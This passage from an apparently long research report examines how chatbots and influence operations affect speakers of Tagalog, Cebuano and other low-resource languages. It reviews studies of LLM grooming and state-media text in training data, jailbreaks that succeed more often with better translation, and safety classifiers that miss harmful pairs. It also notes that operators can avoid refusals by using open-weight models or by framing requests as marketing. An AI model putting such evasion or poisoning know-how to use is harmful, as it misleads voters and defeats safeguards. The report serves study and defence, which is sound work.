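The Pravda network is a group of websites that has published pro-Kremlin articles since April 2022. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet some of the sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard figures reported by the German broadcaster DW. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are really meant to be picked up by the software that collects text for AI models and search engines. They call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

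NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, using neutral, leading and malicious prompts. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly, according to an extract from NewsGuard's report on infoDOCKET (2025).

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the other 30 that cited Pravda cast doubt on the claim, but about ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

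Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, did not publish them all, and counted some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Their own set included five of NewsGuard's prompts, three about widely debunked claims, and five about details found only in Pravda stories. Nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to the narrow prompts, both NewsGuard's and their own. They conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, since successful grooming should affect answers on many subjects.

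This is good evidence against the idea that Russia has shifted what chatbots say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate grooming, because someone trying to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare, a site on security and law, argues that some failures are accidental and others come from deliberate attempts. The experiment with planted pages shows that such an attempt can work on a small scale, so it may not need 3.6 million articles.

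For this reason, a low-resource language could take little effort to target. But the prompts in the Pravda studies were mainly in English, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two Pravda links in the five languages it studied, so there is little direct evidence about smaller languages.

### State media in training text

The strongest research on the training route is Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six linked studies published in *Nature*. Five are about China, where researchers can identify articles that the government scripted or selected for an official app:

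| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Compared those articles with 189 million Chinese documents in an open training dataset | 1.64 per cent of the documents overlapped heavily, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia |
| Gave commercial models the first half of typical state phrases | The models completed 3 to almost 10 per cent of them |
| Gave Llama 2 13B extra training on scripted news | After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time |
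| Had nine people compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, against about half for questions on other subjects |
| Repeated the comparison with real users' questions, several models and an AI judge | The Chinese answers were again more favourable |
| Compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries | The local-language answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free |

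The extra-training experiment is the most persuasive because it tests cause and effect. Training Llama on ordinary Chinese web text made it friendlier to the government, but training it on scripted news had a larger effect. The effect spread most strongly to traditional Chinese, then to Japanese, then to Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. There was also some effect in English. If the same pattern holds for other languages, English text may influence answers in Tagalog fairly easily, since the two languages share an alphabet and many words.

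Blocking government websites would leave most of this material in place, because other sites have copied the wording. Only 12 per cent of the overlapping documents came from a known government or news site. The overlap was much higher on political subjects, at about 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword. The 24 per cent was the highest figure for any keyword, but Lin and Blachez cite it as the share for content on leaders and institutions in general.

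The 37-country comparison is correlational, and it measures how favourable an answer is, not whether it is false. Waight and colleagues ran it in early 2025 on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each country they chose is home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. The Philippines is not among the 37.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Tagalog and Cebuano meet both language conditions. But the Philippine government doesn't script the national press as China's does, so the same effect is less likely there.

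State media do make up a large share of the web text in some low-resource languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media pages in a large open training dataset and sorted the outlets by whether the state controls their editorial decisions. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters:

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets, % |
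|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Amharic | 6.5 | 43.7 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4 | 0.0 |

The share is about 1.0 per cent in Russian and 0.2 per cent in Chinese, which have far more other text. A few outlets can therefore matter more in a language with little text, but they can improve the supply as well as distort it. Nearly all the state media in Hausa come from independent broadcasters, while most in Khmer are state-controlled. The 14 languages with the highest shares, all at least 5.1 per cent, do not include Tagalog or Cebuano.

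Reliable publishers may also be making the problem worse by blocking the software that collects web pages for AI training. In English, state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets opting out. If Philippine newsrooms did the same, they would protect their work but leave fewer reliable pages about the country for training models.

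Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media before answering. They asked four older models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. Reading state media made the answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and more in only 2. Reading Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the answer key. Answers in different languages diverged most when the models read only media from the country associated with the question's language. Pooling the rival countries' media made the answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate.

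### Cebuano Wikipedia

Cebuano has one of the largest Wikipedias in the world, with about six million articles. By the usual estimates, a program called Lsjbot generated more than 95 per cent of them. The Swedish academic Sverker Johansson designed it to turn databases of species and places into short articles. The site has roughly 200 or fewer editors in a typical month, or about 30,000 articles per editor, compared with fewer than 100 on English Wikipedia.

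A typical article gives the family of a beetle, or the height and climate of a hill in another country. Mistakes in the databases, such as misplaced or duplicate lakes, carry over into the articles. The articles contain little information and are sometimes wrong, but they aren't propaganda, because nobody wrote them to change readers' opinions. They also contain almost nothing about Philippine politics, so there can be six million articles and still a data void on most candidates for mayor.

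Some developers have certainly trained models on Cebuano Wikipedia. Google's multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained on the hundred or so largest Wikipedias, and Cebuano was probably among them because of Lsjbot's articles. It is unclear how much of Cebuano Wikipedia today's chatbots were trained on, because companies rarely publish their training data by language. Many developers remove near-duplicate pages, which would exclude many of Lsjbot's articles. Training on the remaining articles could still lead a model to write Cebuano in the style of a list of place names.

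The shortage of editors creates a separate risk. A false paragraph about a politician could stay on Wikipedia for a long time before anyone noticed, and chatbots and search engines tend to treat the site as reliable. Someone could exploit this weakness, but I know of no documented case in Cebuano.

### False answers in Hausa

A model can give dangerous answers in Hausa without repeating propaganda. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, when asked in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison, described both as though they were food. In a survey of 61 people, 98 per cent knew the products were toxic, and the rest had not heard of them.

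The published transcripts suggest gaps in the model's vocabulary. It identified *fiya-fiya* as moringa leaves and *shinkafar bera* as a locust, then listed nutritional facts. It also explained when to plant *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a cake). When asked about a conflict caused by bad breath, it interpreted the phrase for "bad breath" as "rumour" and gave an inaccurate account of disputes between Hausa and Fulani people. That answer could inflame ethnic tension even though nobody had planted the falsehood.

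Inuwa-Dutse attributes the errors mainly to too little safety training in languages like Hausa, and says the model favours fluent text over truth. Poor vocabulary seems a simpler explanation for these examples. More training on refusals would not teach a model that *shinkafar bera* is poison, though it might lead the model to express uncertainty.

The study can't show how common such answers are. Inuwa-Dutse designed the prompts to mislead the model, sometimes thanking it for earlier answers to encourage it. The paper does not report the number of prompts or how the model did in English.

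Safety tests can miss factual errors. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, one model gave a fluent answer about Kano's emir but got his name wrong, and the evaluation labelled the answer "helpful".

### Has web search narrowed the gap?

Web search could help speakers of low-resource languages a great deal. A chatbot that can read an English fact-check and explain it in Cebuano doesn't need a Cebuano article on the subject. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, described cases in which a chatbot found the only correction of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. In NPR's test, six chatbots with web access answered 30 English questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters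 of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

Even with web search, the chatbots in the July 2026 audit gave more false answers in Mandarin than in English, partly because they found different sources in each language. The nine-point gap is similar to the eight-point gap between Chinese and English in early 2025, but the two audits used different claims and definitions of failure, so they can't show whether the gap has changed.

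Search can also increase the number of false answers overall. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers with false information in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year. Chatbots gained web search during that year, but they also stopped declining questions about the news, so search may not be the main cause. The rate was just over 28 per cent by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

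For Tagalog and Cebuano, the effect of search depends on which pages the chatbot reads. Li and colleagues cite research showing that multilingual search systems favour sources in the language of the question or in high-resource languages. A Cebuano question could therefore get a good answer if the search leads to English reporting, or a bad one if it leads to a few Cebuano pages. Fact-checks would help in either case. Work by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack and others, cited by NPR, suggests that models handle false claims much better once their training data include articles debunking those claims.

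Researchers could measure this directly in the Philippines by asking the same chatbots, in English, Tagalog, Taglish and Cebuano, about claims that VERA Files has already checked, such as the false report that the Supreme Court had struck down the election postponement. Running each question with web search on and off would show whether search helps. The claims should include rumours about provincial as well as national politics, because the provincial ones get the least English reporting.

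## Do weaker safeguards leave speakers more exposed to influence operations?

Weaker safeguards probably leave Tagalog and Cebuano speakers somewhat more exposed to posts that break a platform's rules, such as threats and red-tagging. They probably make little difference to campaigns of short posts of political praise, which refusals and filters rarely stop in any language. Evidence tracing a Philippine-language campaign from a chatbot's answer to its effect on readers' opinions is hard to find, so these conclusions rest on separate studies of each step.

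### The chain of links

Weak safeguards can increase the influence of AI-written propaganda only if five things are true:

| What has to be true | Evidence in Philippine languages | Evidence in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots comply more readily with harmful requests | Only regional averages that include Tagalog | A probable small gap for single requests in African languages |
| Chatbots write the language well enough | Native-speaker ratings and a real campaign for Tagalog and Taglish; nothing comparable for Cebuano | Mixed results in West African languages |
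| Platforms miss more of the posts | Filter tests in Tagalog and activists' reports, but no platform error rates | Interviews with users and reviewers |
| Real people see the posts | Low engagement for campaigns in English and Taglish | Low engagement for several other campaigns |
| The posts change what people think or do | Untested | Trials in English and Polish, mostly of conversations |

If one of these is false, the effect largely disappears. Language also has to make a difference. A platform that misses a thousand identical comments in Tagalog may miss them in English too, in which case Tagalog speakers are exposed, but no more than English speakers.

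### Does an operator need a jailbreak?

OpenAI's account of the High Five campaign mentions no jailbreak, and the Philippine marketing firm behind it apparently didn't need one. A request for ten-word comments praising the president looks like ordinary marketing work, so even a chatbot that reliably refused harmful requests in Tagalog would probably have written the comments.

Refusals matter more when the request is openly dishonest, such as one for a fake news story. But English safeguards may also be weak against these requests. While building their benchmark, Tasawong and colleagues found that most of the models they tested readily wrote fake news when asked, including about Southeast Asia, so an operator may gain nothing by switching to Tagalog.

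Switching languages can even backfire. In the South African retest, Marx and Dunaiski found that multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded more often where the machine translation was better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the quality measure. They tested only four translated languages, so other differences between the languages could explain part of the correlation.

An operator can also avoid refusals by running an open-weight model, and the cost in quality may be small, at least in Tagalog.

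Safety classifiers don't fill the gap, because they are designed to detect things like hate, violence and crime, and a comment praising a new road contains none of these. They also have trouble when a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer. In the Southeast Asian benchmark, LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified more than 99 per cent of these request-and-answer pairs, often labelling both the request and the answer safe. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, which counts a "sensitive" prompt as safe but a "sensitive" answer as harmful.

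### How well do models write Tagalog and Cebuano?

Bad grammar used to give some protection against foreign operators, and it still exposes some of them. One profile in the Spamouflage network that DFRLab studied wrote, "Little Marcos, die quickly, Support Sara to become president", which few Filipinos would write in English or Tagalog. As models improve, readers lose this clue.

Recent models write Tagalog quite well, though the measurements are small or indirect. The most direct comes from *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of models that generate training data for other models. In a blind test, a native speaker rated 50 Tagalog samples from each of three models on a five-point scale. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B beat GPT-4o mini and Aya Expanse by 1.3 to 1.6 points on fluency and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on cultural accuracy. One annotator's opinion is weak evidence, and GPT-4o mini is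 a small, older model, but the large gap suggests that an operator can run a model privately without settling for clumsy Tagalog.

*PACUTE* (2026) tests whether models understand how Filipino words are built, which is a demanding part of the language. From the root *bili* ("buy"), for example, a speaker forms *bumili* or *binili* depending on whether the sentence focuses on the buyer or the thing bought. When models had to produce word forms, exact-match scores ranged from 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano to 90 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 54 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 82 per cent. These scores probably understate how well the models write, since a model can use a common verb correctly in a sentence and still fail an exercise about the verb's parts.

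Older results look much worse. In FilBench, by Miranda and colleagues, 27 models averaged 17 out of 100 for generating text, compared with 86 for tasks such as sorting articles by topic. Among the leading models, GPT-4o generated text best, scoring 46. These scores are a poor guide to how well models write propaganda. The generation tasks were all translations, and the metric (ROUGE-L) measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation, so a good translation in different words loses points. Many low scores also came from models that answered in the wrong language or kept writing long after finishing the translation, though an operator could delete the extra text in seconds.

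Training on regional text raised overall FilBench scores but did not clearly improve generation. On the generation tasks, the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3, which Singapore's national AI programme adapted for Southeast Asia, scored 23.95, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.03.

Taglish poses a different difficulty. *Batayan* warns that much existing Filipino data reads like translated English, and models trained on it may write that way too. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) studied mixed-language text in 16 language pairs. Native speakers found the text more natural when the non-English language supplied the grammar, but models performed better when English did. If this holds for Taglish, an AI-written comment may sound odd because it inserts Tagalog words into an English sentence. High Five's comments were so short that this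 would hardly have been noticeable.

FilBench tests translation from Cebuano into English, but not from English into Cebuano. A model's ability to read Cebuano is weak evidence that it can write Cebuano well enough to fool someone in Davao. Results from West Africa show that the quality of generated text can vary a lot between languages with little data. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), 76 per cent of Gemini's creative texts in Hausa were valid, but only 28 per cent of those in Fongbe, a language of Benin.

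An operator doesn't need a chatbot to write Cebuano, however. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that Google's translation system gave the best results for most languages and that chatbots were generally not competitive in low-resource ones. Exceptions included translation into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, where GPT-5.4 scored highest. Google Translate has covered Cebuano for years, though local idiom would still be hard to get right.

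Better models help defenders as well as operators. They can give platforms better Cebuano classifiers and make it cheaper for fact-checkers to publish in Cebuano.

### Can anyone detect AI-made posts?

Detectors of AI-written text are unlikely to make up for weak safeguards, because public tools can fail badly outside English. Published tests in Tagalog or Cebuano are hard to find, but *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81 per cent of human-written passages as AI-written and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text.

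These tools still performed poorly after the researchers changed the threshold. When each was set to flag only 1 per cent of human passages in a Kazakh sample, none caught more than 1.3 per cent of machine passages. If such a detector screened 1,000 comments, 50 of them AI-written, it would flag about ten human comments and, at best, one written by AI.

AI-written text would be even harder to detect in short comments. A detector also can't identify a deceptive campaign, because a shopkeeper may use a chatbot to edit an honest complaint about the mayor, and a paid commenter may write lies by hand.

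Fake audio is different because a detector can pick up traces of the software that made it. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) compared detectors across languages and found that the amount of web text in a language did not predict how well they performed. One detector, AASIST, had an error rate of 27 per cent in Russian and 26 per cent in Chinese, but 11 per cent in Irish and 2 per cent in Latvian. The best detector had an error rate below 1 per cent in all four. It might do well in Tagalog too, though voice generators have improved since 2024, and a clip forwarded several times on Messenger is harder to analyse than a clean recording.

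Listeners can't reliably spot fake speech. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played 529 people real and fake speech in English and Mandarin. The listeners were unreliable in both languages, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

Many signs of video manipulation are in the face or the lighting, so a detector may not need to process the language. Recycled footage with a new soundtrack, such as the video of a Serbian protest that someone passed off as a rally for Duterte, may contain no AI-generated material.

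Platforms can find networks more reliably from how accounts behave. Both networks on the activists' pages coordinated reactions from hundreds to thousands of profiles, which DFRLab thinks should be trivial for a platform to flag. Flagging them requires no knowledge of Tagalog. The activists had tried letting only long-term followers comment, but the fake profiles got around this by liking the page first. Meta has also stopped showing who shares a post, which makes it harder for outside researchers to see where such material spreads.

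### How many more posts get through?

An invented example shows what a gap in filtering could mean. Imagine 100 harmful posts in English and 100 in Tagalog, and a filter with the recall that OpenAI's moderation tool had on harmful requests:

| | English | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Posts caught | 54 | 22 |
| Posts left | 46 | 78 |
| Views, if each remaining post gets 5 | 230 | 390 |
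| Views, if nobody reads them | 0 | 0 |

Tagalog readers face 1.7 times as many surviving posts (78 divided by 46). In general, the number of views is

views = N × (1 − r) × v

where N is the number of posts, r is the filter's recall and v is the average number of real views per surviving post. A gap in recall has the most effect when N and v are both large. If v is close to zero, it hardly matters.

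The example overstates the problem for praise and ordinary political insults. A filter for harmful content would catch almost none of these in either language, so about 100 posts would stay up in each. The example fits red-tagging better, because a platform may have a rule against it and a classifier to enforce that rule. But the recall figures come from requests to a chatbot, and Facebook's own classifiers may do better or worse.

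Reach depends on factors that a filter doesn't control. A single influencer's post with 10,000 views would reach more people than all 78 surviving Tagalog posts in the example. High Five's comments got single-digit engagement at most, and even that may overstate the campaign's reach. On TikTok, the comments clustered under the operation's own videos, and OpenAI warns that so much fake commenting makes the engagement figures hard to interpret.

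Comments under a popular news story are harder to assess, because Facebook doesn't publish the number of views for each comment. The activists' pages may be the worst case, because their followers came to read about something they care about and found accusations in the comments.

### Can AI-written messages change votes?

Conversations with AI can shift people's stated voting intentions, and not only in English. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Each participant discussed the election with a chatbot instructed to support one of the two main candidates. The Polish trial, which 2,118 people completed, included conversations in Polish.

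The table compares people who talked with a chatbot favouring a candidate with those whose chatbot favoured the rival. It gives the difference in the share who said they would vote for that candidate, in percentage points:

| Country | Candidate | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| US | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
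| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The Polish estimates are imprecise because they describe the standard version of the chatbot, which only 523 participants used. The others talked with versions that avoided facts, personal details or specific persuasion techniques. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* notes that it is hard to say why the effects were so much larger in Canada and Poland than in the US. Opinions of Harris and Trump may have been more fixed.

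Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplementary material, the American participants were told the AI was neutral and learned about its instructions afterwards. This makes the trial more like a covert campaign than Nature Asia suggests, although participants still knew they were talking to an AI, unlike readers of fake comments.

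The trial shows that AI persuasion can work in a language other than English, but not how large the effect would be in the Philippines. Polish has far more web text than Tagalog, and Filipino voters may weigh different considerations. The difference in format matters even more. Participants in the trial had agreed to a conversation and wrote about an issue they cared about before it began, while High Five posted slogans under news stories.

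AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation. In a large British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. A ten-word comment from a stranger is probably less persuasive than either, but the trials did not test the effect of large numbers of such comments.

It is also uncertain whether AI would persuade people better than the staff it replaces. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised effect of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied widely between studies, and in some of them one side clearly did better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than experts,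 including elite debaters, in live conversations. Three of its four studies were about British policy and the other was about real donations to charity. Both findings can be right if AI's advantage lies mainly in long exchanges.

A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss a change in the behaviour a campaign wants to influence, or find a change of opinion that doesn't affect how people vote.

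Cost may limit the use of persuasive chatbots for now. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments that estimated the cost of persuading one voter at 48 to 75 US dollars with a chatbot and 100 dollars with traditional methods, which currently reach more people. These figures are unlikely to apply in the Philippines, where labour is much cheaper.

### Causes that have little to do with language

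The Philippines has an experienced industry of paid political persuasion that would exist even if every filter worked perfectly in Tagalog. Researchers Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes, cited by DFRLab, found that the chief architects of disinformation campaigns often come from advertising and public relations. Their 2018 report, *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, describes a hierarchy in which strategists design a campaign, paid influencers spread its messages, and lower-paid workers run the fake accounts.

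High Five, which was run by a marketing company, fits this pattern well. AI can replace some comment writers, but it is less able to replace a strategist's political contacts or an influencer's followers. In the formula, the industry raises both N and v, while weak filters lower r.

Dependence on Facebook also raises v in the Philippines, because a campaign can reach most of the country through one company. A mistake in Facebook's enforcement therefore affects far more people than it would in a country where readers use many sites. Philippine mobile carriers have also offered Facebook without data charges, so someone with no data left could see a false headline there but not open the article that corrects it.

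Some enforcement failures involve identity or incentives. One page in the state-aligned network ran an ad against a student group without labelling it as political, and Facebook took the ad down. Labelling it correctly would have required the advertiser to disclose who was paying. That rule works the same way in any language, so a platform can apply it more strictly without hiring translators.

These causes make simple comparisons between countries misleading. If Filipinos see more propaganda than Germans, the reason could be weaker filters in Tagalog, but also cheap labour, Facebook's dominance or the feud between the Marcos and Duterte camps. Even within the Philippines, Cebuano and Tagalog speakers differ in politics as well as language, because the Duterte family's home region is largely Cebuano-speaking.

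### How could researchers isolate the effect of language?

Researchers would need to compare languages within the same country, on the same platform and during the same campaign. Meta could run the best version of this study. It would first identify networks of fake accounts from login data and timing, without using the text of their posts, because a search based on text would find more networks in the languages Meta's software processes best.

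Meta would then randomly choose half of the networks in each language for better review, with recalibrated classifiers and reviewers who speak the language. The other half would get the usual treatment. The outcome to measure is the number of views from real accounts before removal. These results are invented:

| Average views per network | Usual review | Better review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
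| English | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Cebuano | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% |

A result like this would mean that weak language support caused much of the exposure in Cebuano. If better review made little difference in either language, the PR industry and Facebook's reach would be more likely explanations. Comparing hired firms with volunteer networks in the same language would help show how much the industry contributes. Meta would also have to remove the most dangerous posts in both groups, regardless of the study design.

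A university could do a smaller study without Meta's help. Its researchers could collect existing red-tagging posts in English, Tagalog, Taglish and Cebuano, match them by accusation and type of account, and report them all to Facebook. After 30 days, they would count how many were gone. If the removal rate in English were 59 per cent, as in Karapatan's figures, they would need roughly 200 posts in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate of 45 per cent in Cebuano, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more if some posts came from the same network, because those tend to be removed or left up together.

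To test persuasion, researchers could show bilingual volunteers a mock news page about fictional candidates, in either English or Cebuano. Some volunteers would see friendly comments under the story, and others would see none. Using fictional candidates would avoid influencing a real election, though people may be easier to sway about a politician they have never heard of.
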